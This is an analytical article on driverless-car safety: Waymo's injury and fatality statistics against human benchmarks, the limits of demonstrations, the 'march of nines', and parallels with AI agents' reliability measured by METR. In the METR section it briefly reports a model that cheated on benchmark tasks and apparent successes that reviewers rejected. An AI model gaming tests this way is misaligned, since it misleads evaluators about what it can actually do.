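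In practice, Tesla is also opening its robotaxi service city by city. According to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, most of its robotaxis were in Texas and Florida at the start of December 2026, and the company was extending its Austin area north to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. An unofficial tracker put the fleet at more than 1,300 cars. Tesla hasn't made clear whether its 10 million miles include those driven with a supervisor. Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas, and offered freeway rides in five of them before the November suspension.

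The two companies still disagree about how much preparation a new city will need, and counting cities or miles is not enough to tell which is right. Tesla sells software that can be used almost anywhere, but only while the car's owner watches the road. Its Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, ran only in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on 12 December.

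## What do hundreds of millions of driverless miles show?

Only Waymo has driven enough miles with nobody at the wheel, and published enough data about them, to be compared with human drivers. Its cars injure people much less often than human drivers do in the same cities. It is too early to tell whether they also kill fewer people. Most of the odd failures behind Waymo's recalls don't appear in the injury figures, because they seldom hurt anybody.

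### Waymo's figures

Waymo's latest release, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives these rates per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
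| Airbag inflated in the Waymo, or in the human driver's own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. Its cars had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 percent fewer with cyclists and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists. There is no sign that the cars protect their passengers at the expense of people outside.

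In the previous release, which covered 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported almost the same reductions: 94 percent for serious crashes and 82 percent for both injury crashes and airbag deployments. The similarity is limited evidence that safety held steady, because each release adds one quarter of data to all the earlier ones. If the injury rate had doubled in the latest quarter, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 to 79 percent.

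### How Waymo makes the comparison

A federal order requires companies to report their driverless cars' crashes to NHTSA. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anybody involved was allegedly hurt, regardless of who was at fault. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* describes a crash in which, according to Waymo, another vehicle pushed a police car into a Waymo waiting at a traffic light. A crash like that in one of the five areas would count as a Waymo injury crash. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police records wouldn't list a human driver's car in those cases either.

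The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, without freeways. Waymo then adjusts it for where its cars drive. In essence, if *wᵢ* is the share of Waymo's miles in district *i* and *hᵢ* is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

H = Σ wᵢhᵢ

Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles in the centre. Their average is three. If robotaxis drive three quarters of their miles in the centre, the right benchmark is five, the average human drivers would have with that mix of miles. A robotaxi fleet with one injury crash per million miles would have 80 percent fewer injury crashes than this benchmark, but only 67 percent fewer than the unadjusted human average.

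The last step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so the police figure is divided by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's advantage would be 74 percent. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

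Waymo's researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, in papers covering the first 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. One of its known gaps is that it can't adjust for human drivers crashing more often late at night, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. If robotaxis do more of their driving late at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than the comparison shows.

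The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims instead. In 25 million miles of driving, Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent compared with people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

### The insurers' institute checks the result

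The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026 as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To allow for unreported human crashes, the researchers removed minor crashes from Waymo's count rather than raising the human figure. They read the companies' written accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

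The researchers began with 977 incidents reported across all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. About a quarter were not crashes, did not happen on a public road, or happened under manual control. Of the other 736, the researchers judged only 22 percent worth reporting, even counting doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 60 and 75 percent.

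The 68 percent figure covers reportable crashes of every severity, while Waymo's 82 percent covers only injury crashes. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's. But the 81 percent is based on 14 crashes, and the reports don't give the severity of another seven. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72 percent.

Empty cars also improve Waymo's injury figures. Of the 64 Waymos that crashed, 31 were empty. Crashes involving those cars may have injured someone 19 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent when the Waymo had people in it. If every Waymo had been occupied, the 81 percent figure would have been roughly 74 percent. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its cars have just as large an advantage in crashes that set off airbags.

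Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer people in cars can count as a real benefit, unless empty robotaxis add too much traffic. Waymo says its cars would cause a net increase in crashes only if they increased total traffic by over 80 percent, but here Waymo understates its case. At 18 percent of the human crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before crashes increased.

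### Where the two comparisons disagree

The two comparisons agree less well for individual cities. The first two columns give human injury crashes per million miles, and the last two compare Waymo's cars with human drivers.

| Area | Waymo's human benchmark | IIHS's human benchmark | Injury crashes, according to Waymo | All reportable crashes, according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
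| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% fewer | 3% more |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported injuries roughly explains why Waymo's benchmark is higher. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as Teoh and colleagues' after that correction, probably mainly because they used the whole urban area, including Oakland and its surroundings, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's 90 percent figure therefore depends heavily on its adjustment for location.

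The institute's 35 percent figure for San Francisco is probably too low. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests it may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the study's numbers fit that explanation. About 53 percent of police-reported crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 44 percent in Los Angeles and 29 percent in Phoenix. Bay Area police may record fewer minor crashes, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are.

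Even in the comparison least favourable to Waymo, between its own fuller count of injury crashes and the institute's lower benchmark, its cars had 47 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, 50 percent fewer in Los Angeles, 58 percent fewer in Phoenix and 63 percent fewer in Austin. These figures are rough because the two sources cover different periods, but they make it hard to attribute the whole advantage to Waymo's choice of method.

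The bad result in Austin is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over that distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo would have had 48 percent fewer crashes than human drivers instead of 3 percent more. Two crashes are consistent with anything from a crash rate far below that of human drivers to one nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its 84 percent reduction in injury crashes there is much stronger evidence.

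### More crashes, but fewer per mile

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 2026 crashes. The company's fleet had grown, but its reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

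That tenfold drop exaggerates the improvement, because in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts. On the measure that Teoh and colleagues used, which excludes trivial contacts in every year, Waymo's rate fell by about a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, and that drop could be due to chance.

Many of Waymo's crashes are rear-end collisions, but there is no evidence that its cars are rear-ended more often than human-driven ones, as they might be if they braked unexpectedly. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, describes a typical collision, in which a driver ran into a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian and received a citation for following too closely. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars,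 though with only 13 such crashes, the difference could be due to chance. Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

### Three deaths

By early October 2026, three people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The first death occurred in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. An empty Waymo was stopped at a red light with another car behind it when a human driver's SUV hit the waiting vehicles at high speed. The six-car crash killed one person and injured five, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*.

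The second was a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. An empty Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when the motorcyclist hit it from behind. Boing Boing (2025) reports that another vehicle struck him less than a second later and that its driver fled. A copy of the federal crash report at Platform Aeronaut lists the Waymo's speed as 8 miles an hour.

The third was a man in Dallas, late on 7 August 2026. A car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Cruise crash of 2023 began in a similar way.

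The total may have risen since. On 16 November a speeding driver hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and was in critical condition afterwards, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

### Do the cars kill fewer people?

Only the first two deaths occurred within the 271.3 million miles, because the Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five areas. At the 2013 rate that RAND used, human drivers would have caused 2.96 deaths on average over that distance. Even a fleet with that death rate would have had two or fewer deaths 43 percent of the time.

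RAND's simplest test requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven close to that distance, but two people died during those miles. A test that allows for two deaths in advance requires about 578 million miles, more than twice what Waymo has driven.

RAND's benchmark was deaths per mile across the whole country, including freeways and rural roads. Teoh and colleagues' data provide a better one, the rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets in the four urban areas they studied. That happened 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about once every 45 million miles. Each vehicle in a pile-up counts separately, just as the stopped Waymo in San Francisco does. At that rate, human-driven vehicles would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove, compared with Waymo's two.

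A fleet no better than human drivers would have a 6 percent chance of doing that well. This is encouraging, but it falls just short of the usual 95 percent confidence threshold. The human figures also include motorcycles and trucks, and Waymo divides its miles among the cities differently than human drivers do.

If the comparison leaves out both deaths because the Waymo apparently didn't cause them, it also has to leave out fatal crashes that the human drivers in the benchmark didn't cause. If those drivers caused half of their fatal crashes, which is a guess, an equally dangerous fleet would be expected to cause about three. It would have a 5 percent chance of causing none, so this is borderline evidence too.

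We can't infer a similar reduction in deaths from the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes either. The published rates imply that Waymo had two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. If these include the pile-up and the Tempe crash, as they should, two of the three were fatal. Nearly all the evidence for the reduction therefore concerns serious injuries that people would survive.

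### What the other companies have published

No comparable data exist for any other company, because no national rule requires companies to report driverless mileage. The 10 million robotaxi miles Tesla claims may include supervised miles.

If all of Tesla's miles were driverless and it published detailed crash data, 10 million miles would be enough for a useful comparison of injuries. At the institute's benchmark, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, so eight or fewer by Tesla's cars would show an improvement with 95 percent confidence. Human drivers would cause an average of only about 0.1 deaths over the same distance, which is too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths. The hours of service would also affect the comparison. In early October, Tesla's Austin service stopped at 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said the main obstacle to later hours was avoiding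 pets that are hard to see in the dark.

Amazon's Zoox had 18 crashes in California in roughly the first nine months of 2026, the Los Angeles Times reports. Its crash rate would match Waymo's reported rate if it had driven about 3 million miles, but would be about ten times as high if it had driven 300,000.

Waymo's results don't necessarily apply to its competitors. Cruise also ran driverless cars in San Francisco, and Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of their crashes serious enough to report. They thought Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main cause of 22 percent of those, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. The difference could easily be chance. Cruise's crash rate matters more, but nobody can calculate it without the company's mileage. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best driverless cars crash less often than people, but nobody can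 yet say this of the whole industry.

### Few injuries, many strange mistakes

A car with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers can still drive into a closed lane or lose track of a police officer's signal, because people and software tend to fail in different situations. Most human crashes happen in ordinary situations. In Waymo's human benchmark, collisions between vehicles at intersections account for 404 of roughly 1,024 injury crashes, and single-vehicle crashes account for another 72. The drivers usually knew what to do but were distracted, drunk, tired or going too fast. Waymo's software doesn't get drunk or tired, and its cars had 15 injury crashes of the intersection type and 2 of the single-vehicle type.

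The situations behind Waymo's recalls are often easy for an attentive driver, but they make up such a tiny share of all miles that mistakes in them barely affect the average.

Many of these mistakes, such as the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, also ended without a crash, and others, such as the collisions with gates and the utility pole, injured nobody, so they don't raise the injury rate. When a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance, the injury rate also excludes any resulting harm to the patient, however serious.

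Even a failure that injures people may barely change the average injury rate if it is rare. Suppose Waymo's cars had an additional fault that injured somebody once every 10 million miles. Their injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, and their advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82 to 80 percent. But at 200 million miles a year, the fault would cause 20 injury crashes annually, enough for a recall and a lot of bad publicity.

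The average does limit how much harm the long tail can have done so far. Waymo's total of about 183 injury crashes in those 271.3 million miles already includes any that arose from rare situations, even if nobody recognised them as rare. So rare failures can't have made the cars more dangerous overall than human drivers, at least in terms of injuries on surface streets in these five areas, with remote helpers on duty.

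The mileage record is much weaker evidence about disasters that haven't happened yet. An event that never occurred in 271.3 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles, by the rule of three, or about twice a year at 200 million miles a year. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened.

### What defenders and critics conclude

Defenders of driverless cars think they should be judged by their average safety record. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, said people should judge the technology on consistent data from millions of miles, not on "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. Kris Kusano, who oversees this research at Waymo, calls the evidence that its cars are safer than average drivers in their cities "quite conclusive", which is a fair description of the injury data.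 Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that many of the 78 injury or airbag crashes it reviewed, from August 2025 to March 2026, involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

Adkins is right that one video can't establish a crash rate, but it can reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide such a fault. Regulators need both kinds of evidence because a crash rate is a poor guide to which fault needs repairing next.

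Some critics, including Streetsblog USA, accept the numbers but think human drivers are too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating human drivers doesn't by itself make a car safe, because the human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive driving. Without deaths linked to alcohol, distraction and drowsiness, the national death rate for 2024 would be about 40 percent lower. If the human injury crash rate were lower by the same share, Waymo's cars would still have about 70 percent fewer injury crashes than attentive, sober drivers.

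Others question how far the results extend. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks driverless cars are "likely quite safer" than people in most conditions, but only where companies now allow them to drive. Waymo's benchmark comes from the same areas, so the restriction doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the 82 percent may not hold on freeways, in snow or in a new city.

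Sceptics also warn that companies have an incentive to leave out crashes or understate their severity. The concern has some basis, because Cruise failed to report its 2023 pedestrian crash fully and later reached a consent order with NHTSA. Hiding enough injury crashes to change Waymo's overall result would be much harder. Waymo's true total would match the human benchmark only if it had left out more than 800 injury crashes, and most of those would have involved other drivers, pedestrians or passengers with good reason to complain.

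## What does a good demonstration say about the work that remains?

Researchers needed tens of millions of driverless miles to show that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Most people judge a driverless car from one ride or a video. A good ride shows that the car can handle ordinary driving, but both a car that is nearly ready and one that needs ten more years of work can give a good ride.

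### A hundred clean trips

A demonstration consists mostly of common situations because driving does. The company usually also picks the route, the weather and the recording it publishes, so a demonstration tends to show even fewer rare situations than ordinary driving.

Suppose a car completes 100 randomly chosen trips without a failure. By the rule of three, an observer can be 95 percent confident only that the car fails on fewer than about 3 percent of its trips. At half a million trips a week, that rate would mean 15,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the service would have fewer than 50 failures a week, the car would need to complete about 30,000 trips without a failure.

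| Share of trips the car completes | Chance of 100 clean trips in a row | Failures a week in 500,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 50,000 |
| 99% | 37% | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 500 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 50 |

The hundred trips rule out the car in the first row. They hardly help to distinguish the cars in the last two rows, even though one fails ten times as often as the other.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the car had driven perfectly and that he had thought the technology was very close. In California's first reporting period, which began in the autumn of 2014, Google's cars averaged 1,244 miles per disengagement. At that rate, a 20-mile ride has a 98 percent chance of needing no takeover, so he should have expected a perfect ride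 even though the car was still far from ready.

Karpathy now says demos leave him "extremely unimpressed", though he thinks a little better of one that visitors can try for themselves.

### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work that follows a demonstration a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of effort. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there and says that more remain.

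If each nine costs *c*, then after a developer has spent *W* the failure rate is

R = R₀ × 10^(−W/c)

Every unit of work therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. This is plausible for improvements that help everywhere at once, such as a better sensor, but much less so for repairs that each fix one kind of failure. In the heavy tail model with *a* = 2, a tenfold gain takes ten times as many repairs, so each nine takes ten times as many as the one before.

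The dates of Google's project don't show how long each nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in the failure rate) took, because nobody has published comparable failure rates for them. The project's cars finished their first 100-mile route without help in December 2009. Services with nobody at the wheel arrived about 11 years later, around 2020, and about five years after that, by February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. If the cars gained three nines in the first 11 years, each took 3.7 years on average, and if they gained six, each took 1.8. After 2020, Waymo also spent time on permits, vehicles and new cities, which add riders but don't necessarily make the cars more reliable.

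California's disengagement reports allow a slightly better test. Google's miles per disengagement rose from 1,244 to about 5,100 in one year, a gain of 0.6 of a nine. Karpathy's estimate for Tesla is 0.4 to 0.6 of a nine per year. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Google's covers only one year and uses a poor measure, while Karpathy's comes from a recollection he was unsure of.

The number of years spent is also a poor measure of cost. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, put the industry's funding at over $100 billion. Annual spending must have been far higher by then than when Google started, so if each additional nine of reliability took about the same time, each probably cost more than the last. Some of the improvement also came from using remote helpers and limiting where the cars drive, which reduce failures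 without improving the driving.

A company could test Karpathy's claim by plotting nines against total spending from its own records, though none has published such a series. It would need to count the same kind of failure on the same roads with the same amount of remote help. A straight line across three or four nines would support him. If the line flattened, each nine would be costing more than the last, as one would expect from a heavy tail of situations fixed one at a time. If it steepened, what the company learned from some situations would probably be helping it handle others.

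### Wentworth's insurance company

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, is more pessimistic than Karpathy about developers who only fix problems as they come up. He imagines a fire insurer for which the probability of a claim of size *x* is proportional to 1/xᵏ, with *k* between 1 and 2. Although every claim is finite, the average claim is infinite, because the integral of x × 1/xᵏ grows without bound. After each big fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent fires of that sort. Decades later it has eliminated 95 percent of fires, but its expected loss is still infinite because the fires that contribute most to the average are ones it has never seen.

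Critics of the example pointed out that real losses are limited. An insurer can't owe more than it has insured, and one car crash can't kill an unlimited number of people. Wentworth accepts this and says that the practical difficulty is the number of different rare events, each with limited consequences. Suppose a car's software has 100 subsystems, and any six of them can interact to cause a failure. He counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where a problem could occur. That figure counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups of six, which is still too many to check one by one.

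Another critic replied that possible failures may be numerous without being likely. A billion of them together could be rarer than one ordinary fault, and the failures people saw were simpler, such as software misclassifying a woman with a bicycle. Wentworth answered that a team with faults like that hasn't reached the long tail yet. He added that people have a crude backup rule of not hitting things, whether or not they recognise them.

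The better reply is that a product becomes useful once its failures are rare enough, and testing and repair may get it that far even if the tail of rare situations never ends. Waymo supports this, since its cars had a better injury record than human drivers while the company was still discovering new kinds of failure. That record doesn't show that fixing failures one by one was enough, because Waymo also relied on large general models, remote helpers and limits on where its cars drive.

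### Marcus and Cummings on edge cases

Marcus blames the way the software learns. In a 2016 interview he said that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain or anything they hadn't seen before. A person who knows little about parades can still work out that a street full of people is a reason to stop and wait, but software that depends on similar examples may not be able to.

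Marcus repeated the argument after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to run all day and night across San Francisco. Within a week, one driverless car had got stuck in concrete and ten others had stalled after losing contact with their operations centre. Marcus called it insane to expand everywhere without a solution to edge cases. Soon afterwards, a Cruise car was involved in a disastrous crash with a pedestrian. Marcus was right that new edge cases would keep turning up, but Waymo compiled a very good injury record despite them.

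Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, stresses that these failures are hard to predict. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she writes that a car may behave differently on the same road at different times of day, possibly because the sun has moved. In her most instructive example, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The software had guessed where the bus ended from the length of a normal bus and rejected laser measurements that showed its rear correctly.

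Some of her claims have held up less well. She wrote that driverless cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but the insurers' institute later found no sign of this for Waymo. She also wrote that this kind of software cannot assess whether its own estimates are good enough, but the Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin and requested help had detected its own uncertainty.

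### How long a task can AI complete, and how reliably?

All four critics apply the lesson to other kinds of AI. Karpathy cites his years at Tesla as a reason to expect slower progress than many forecasters do. Marcus expects similar trouble with automated doctors and household robots. Their argument depends on the size of the gap between what an AI system can do at its best and what it can do reliably. The research organisation METR has measured part of that gap.

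METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the time people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success, and the 80 percent horizon as the length at which it gives 80 percent. Both horizons measure the difficulty of the work, which the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

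Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column comes from dividing them.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | How many times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
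| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The longest horizons are very uncertain. Estimates of Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon range from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR (2026) also warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to how its researchers analyse them.

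*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) had already found that the tasks AI models could complete 80 percent of the time were about a fifth as long as those they could complete 50 percent of the time. That gap has not closed as models have become able to complete longer tasks.

### The half-life of an AI agent

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for such gaps. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, like the activity of a radioactive substance. If T₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon, the horizon for a success rate *p* is

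Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

This gives an 80 percent horizon about a third (0.32) as long as the 50 percent horizon, a 99 percent horizon about 1/70 as long, and a 99.9 percent horizon about 1/700 as long.

The measured 80 percent horizons are between a quarter and a tenth of the 50 percent horizons, shorter than the third that the half-life model predicts. Hamilton (2026) found a likely reason by reanalysing METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. For every model, the rate was highest at the start and then fell, so the models are less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

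Hamilton's curve has an extra parameter, *k*, which is about 0.6 for most AI systems. It changes the formula to

Tₚ = T₅₀ × (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k)

With *k* = 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is between a seventh and a sixth of the 50 percent horizon, well inside the measured range. The two formulas give very different answers at higher reliability, as this table shows for a 50 percent horizon of 17.4 hours.

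| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Failure rate that falls during the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.6 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 99% | 15 minutes | 54 seconds |
| 99.9% | 90 seconds | 1 second |

Only the first row can be checked against a measurement (3.1 hours), and the others are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that the 99 percent horizons from the two curves differ by a factor of 20. Hamilton thinks it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at a failure rate of one in 10,000, and developers of driverless cars also need a very large number of trials to measure rare failures.

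Ord's first model also implies a march of nines. To gain a nine on tasks of a given length, a system needs a horizon ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings. Ord assumed a doubling every seven months and got about two years per nine. At METR's more recent estimate of 129 days per doubling, each nine would take 14 months. With Hamilton's curve, each nine needs a horizon 46 times as long, which would take about two years even at the faster pace. On either curve, each nine takes the same amount of time, much as each takes the same amount of work in Karpathy's account, though AI companies' spending has also been growing.

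### Where the comparison with driving fails

A car gets one attempt at a junction, while a programmer can run code written by an AI system, see it fail and ask for another version. If each version independently has a 50 percent chance of working, and a test reliably identifies one that works, the programmer has a 97 percent chance of getting working code within five attempts.

In practice, repeated attempts help less than that. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, the system always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, five attempts raise its overall success rate from 50 to 66 percent, and no number of attempts will raise it above 67.

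The method for checking success also has to be reliable. In a METR report covering early 2026, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, according to Metavert. For another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

Unlike an unreliable driver, unreliable AI can still be useful when its work can be checked and retried. A robotaxi that needs a person on one trip in ten can't run without one on board, but a programming assistant that fails half the time may save its user hours if spotting a bad answer is quicker than doing the work. Software is also cheap to copy, and Karpathy agrees with Patel that this should let it spread faster than cars.

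Patel also objects that much of the time spent on driverless cars went into basic perception and common sense, which today's AI models already have. Moving such a model into a new job might then be like moving a finished robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy doubts that the models generalise that well, and the evidence is mixed.

Recent forecasts have been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50 percent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a new model had raised it from about five hours to about 12, and that her forecast already looked much too conservative. In April an early version of Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's tasks. In November METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are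 improving rapidly* that the systems were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

But a benchmark has some of the same weaknesses as a demonstration. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. When METR added more open-ended work, including designing evaluations, its staff judged that none of the evaluations the AI systems produced were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

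Evidence from real work inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's systems finished 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention. The early Mythos Preview, by comparison, had an estimated 80 percent success rate on METR tasks of about three hours. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the same kind of data that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do at work. OpenAI's figure had still doubled from 23 percent in March.

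### Mistakes that nobody can take back

The comparison with driving is strongest where an AI system acts without supervision and nobody can undo the result. Wentworth's example is Knight Capital, a large American trading firm. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release began sending unintended orders to the stock market. Staff stopped it after about 45 minutes, but by then the losses were too large for Knight to survive as an independent company. Correcting the software afterwards couldn't reverse the trades. Karpathy makes a similar point about security flaws that expose millions of people's personal data.

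Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 payments a day and gets 99.9 percent of them right, which leaves about one mistake a day. The mistake takes a minute to correct if a person approves each payment, but somebody loses money if the payments go out unchecked. A demonstration of 100 payments would have about a 90 percent chance of showing no mistakes.

A company can keep most of the benefit by letting the system draft freely and requiring approval only for steps that can't be reversed. This approach is much like an operational design domain and has the same weakness, since somebody has to recognise those steps in advance. The reviewer also has to check each step before approving it. Someone who has seen 999 correct payments in a row may well approve the next without looking, much as Uber's safety driver in Tempe stopped watching the road.
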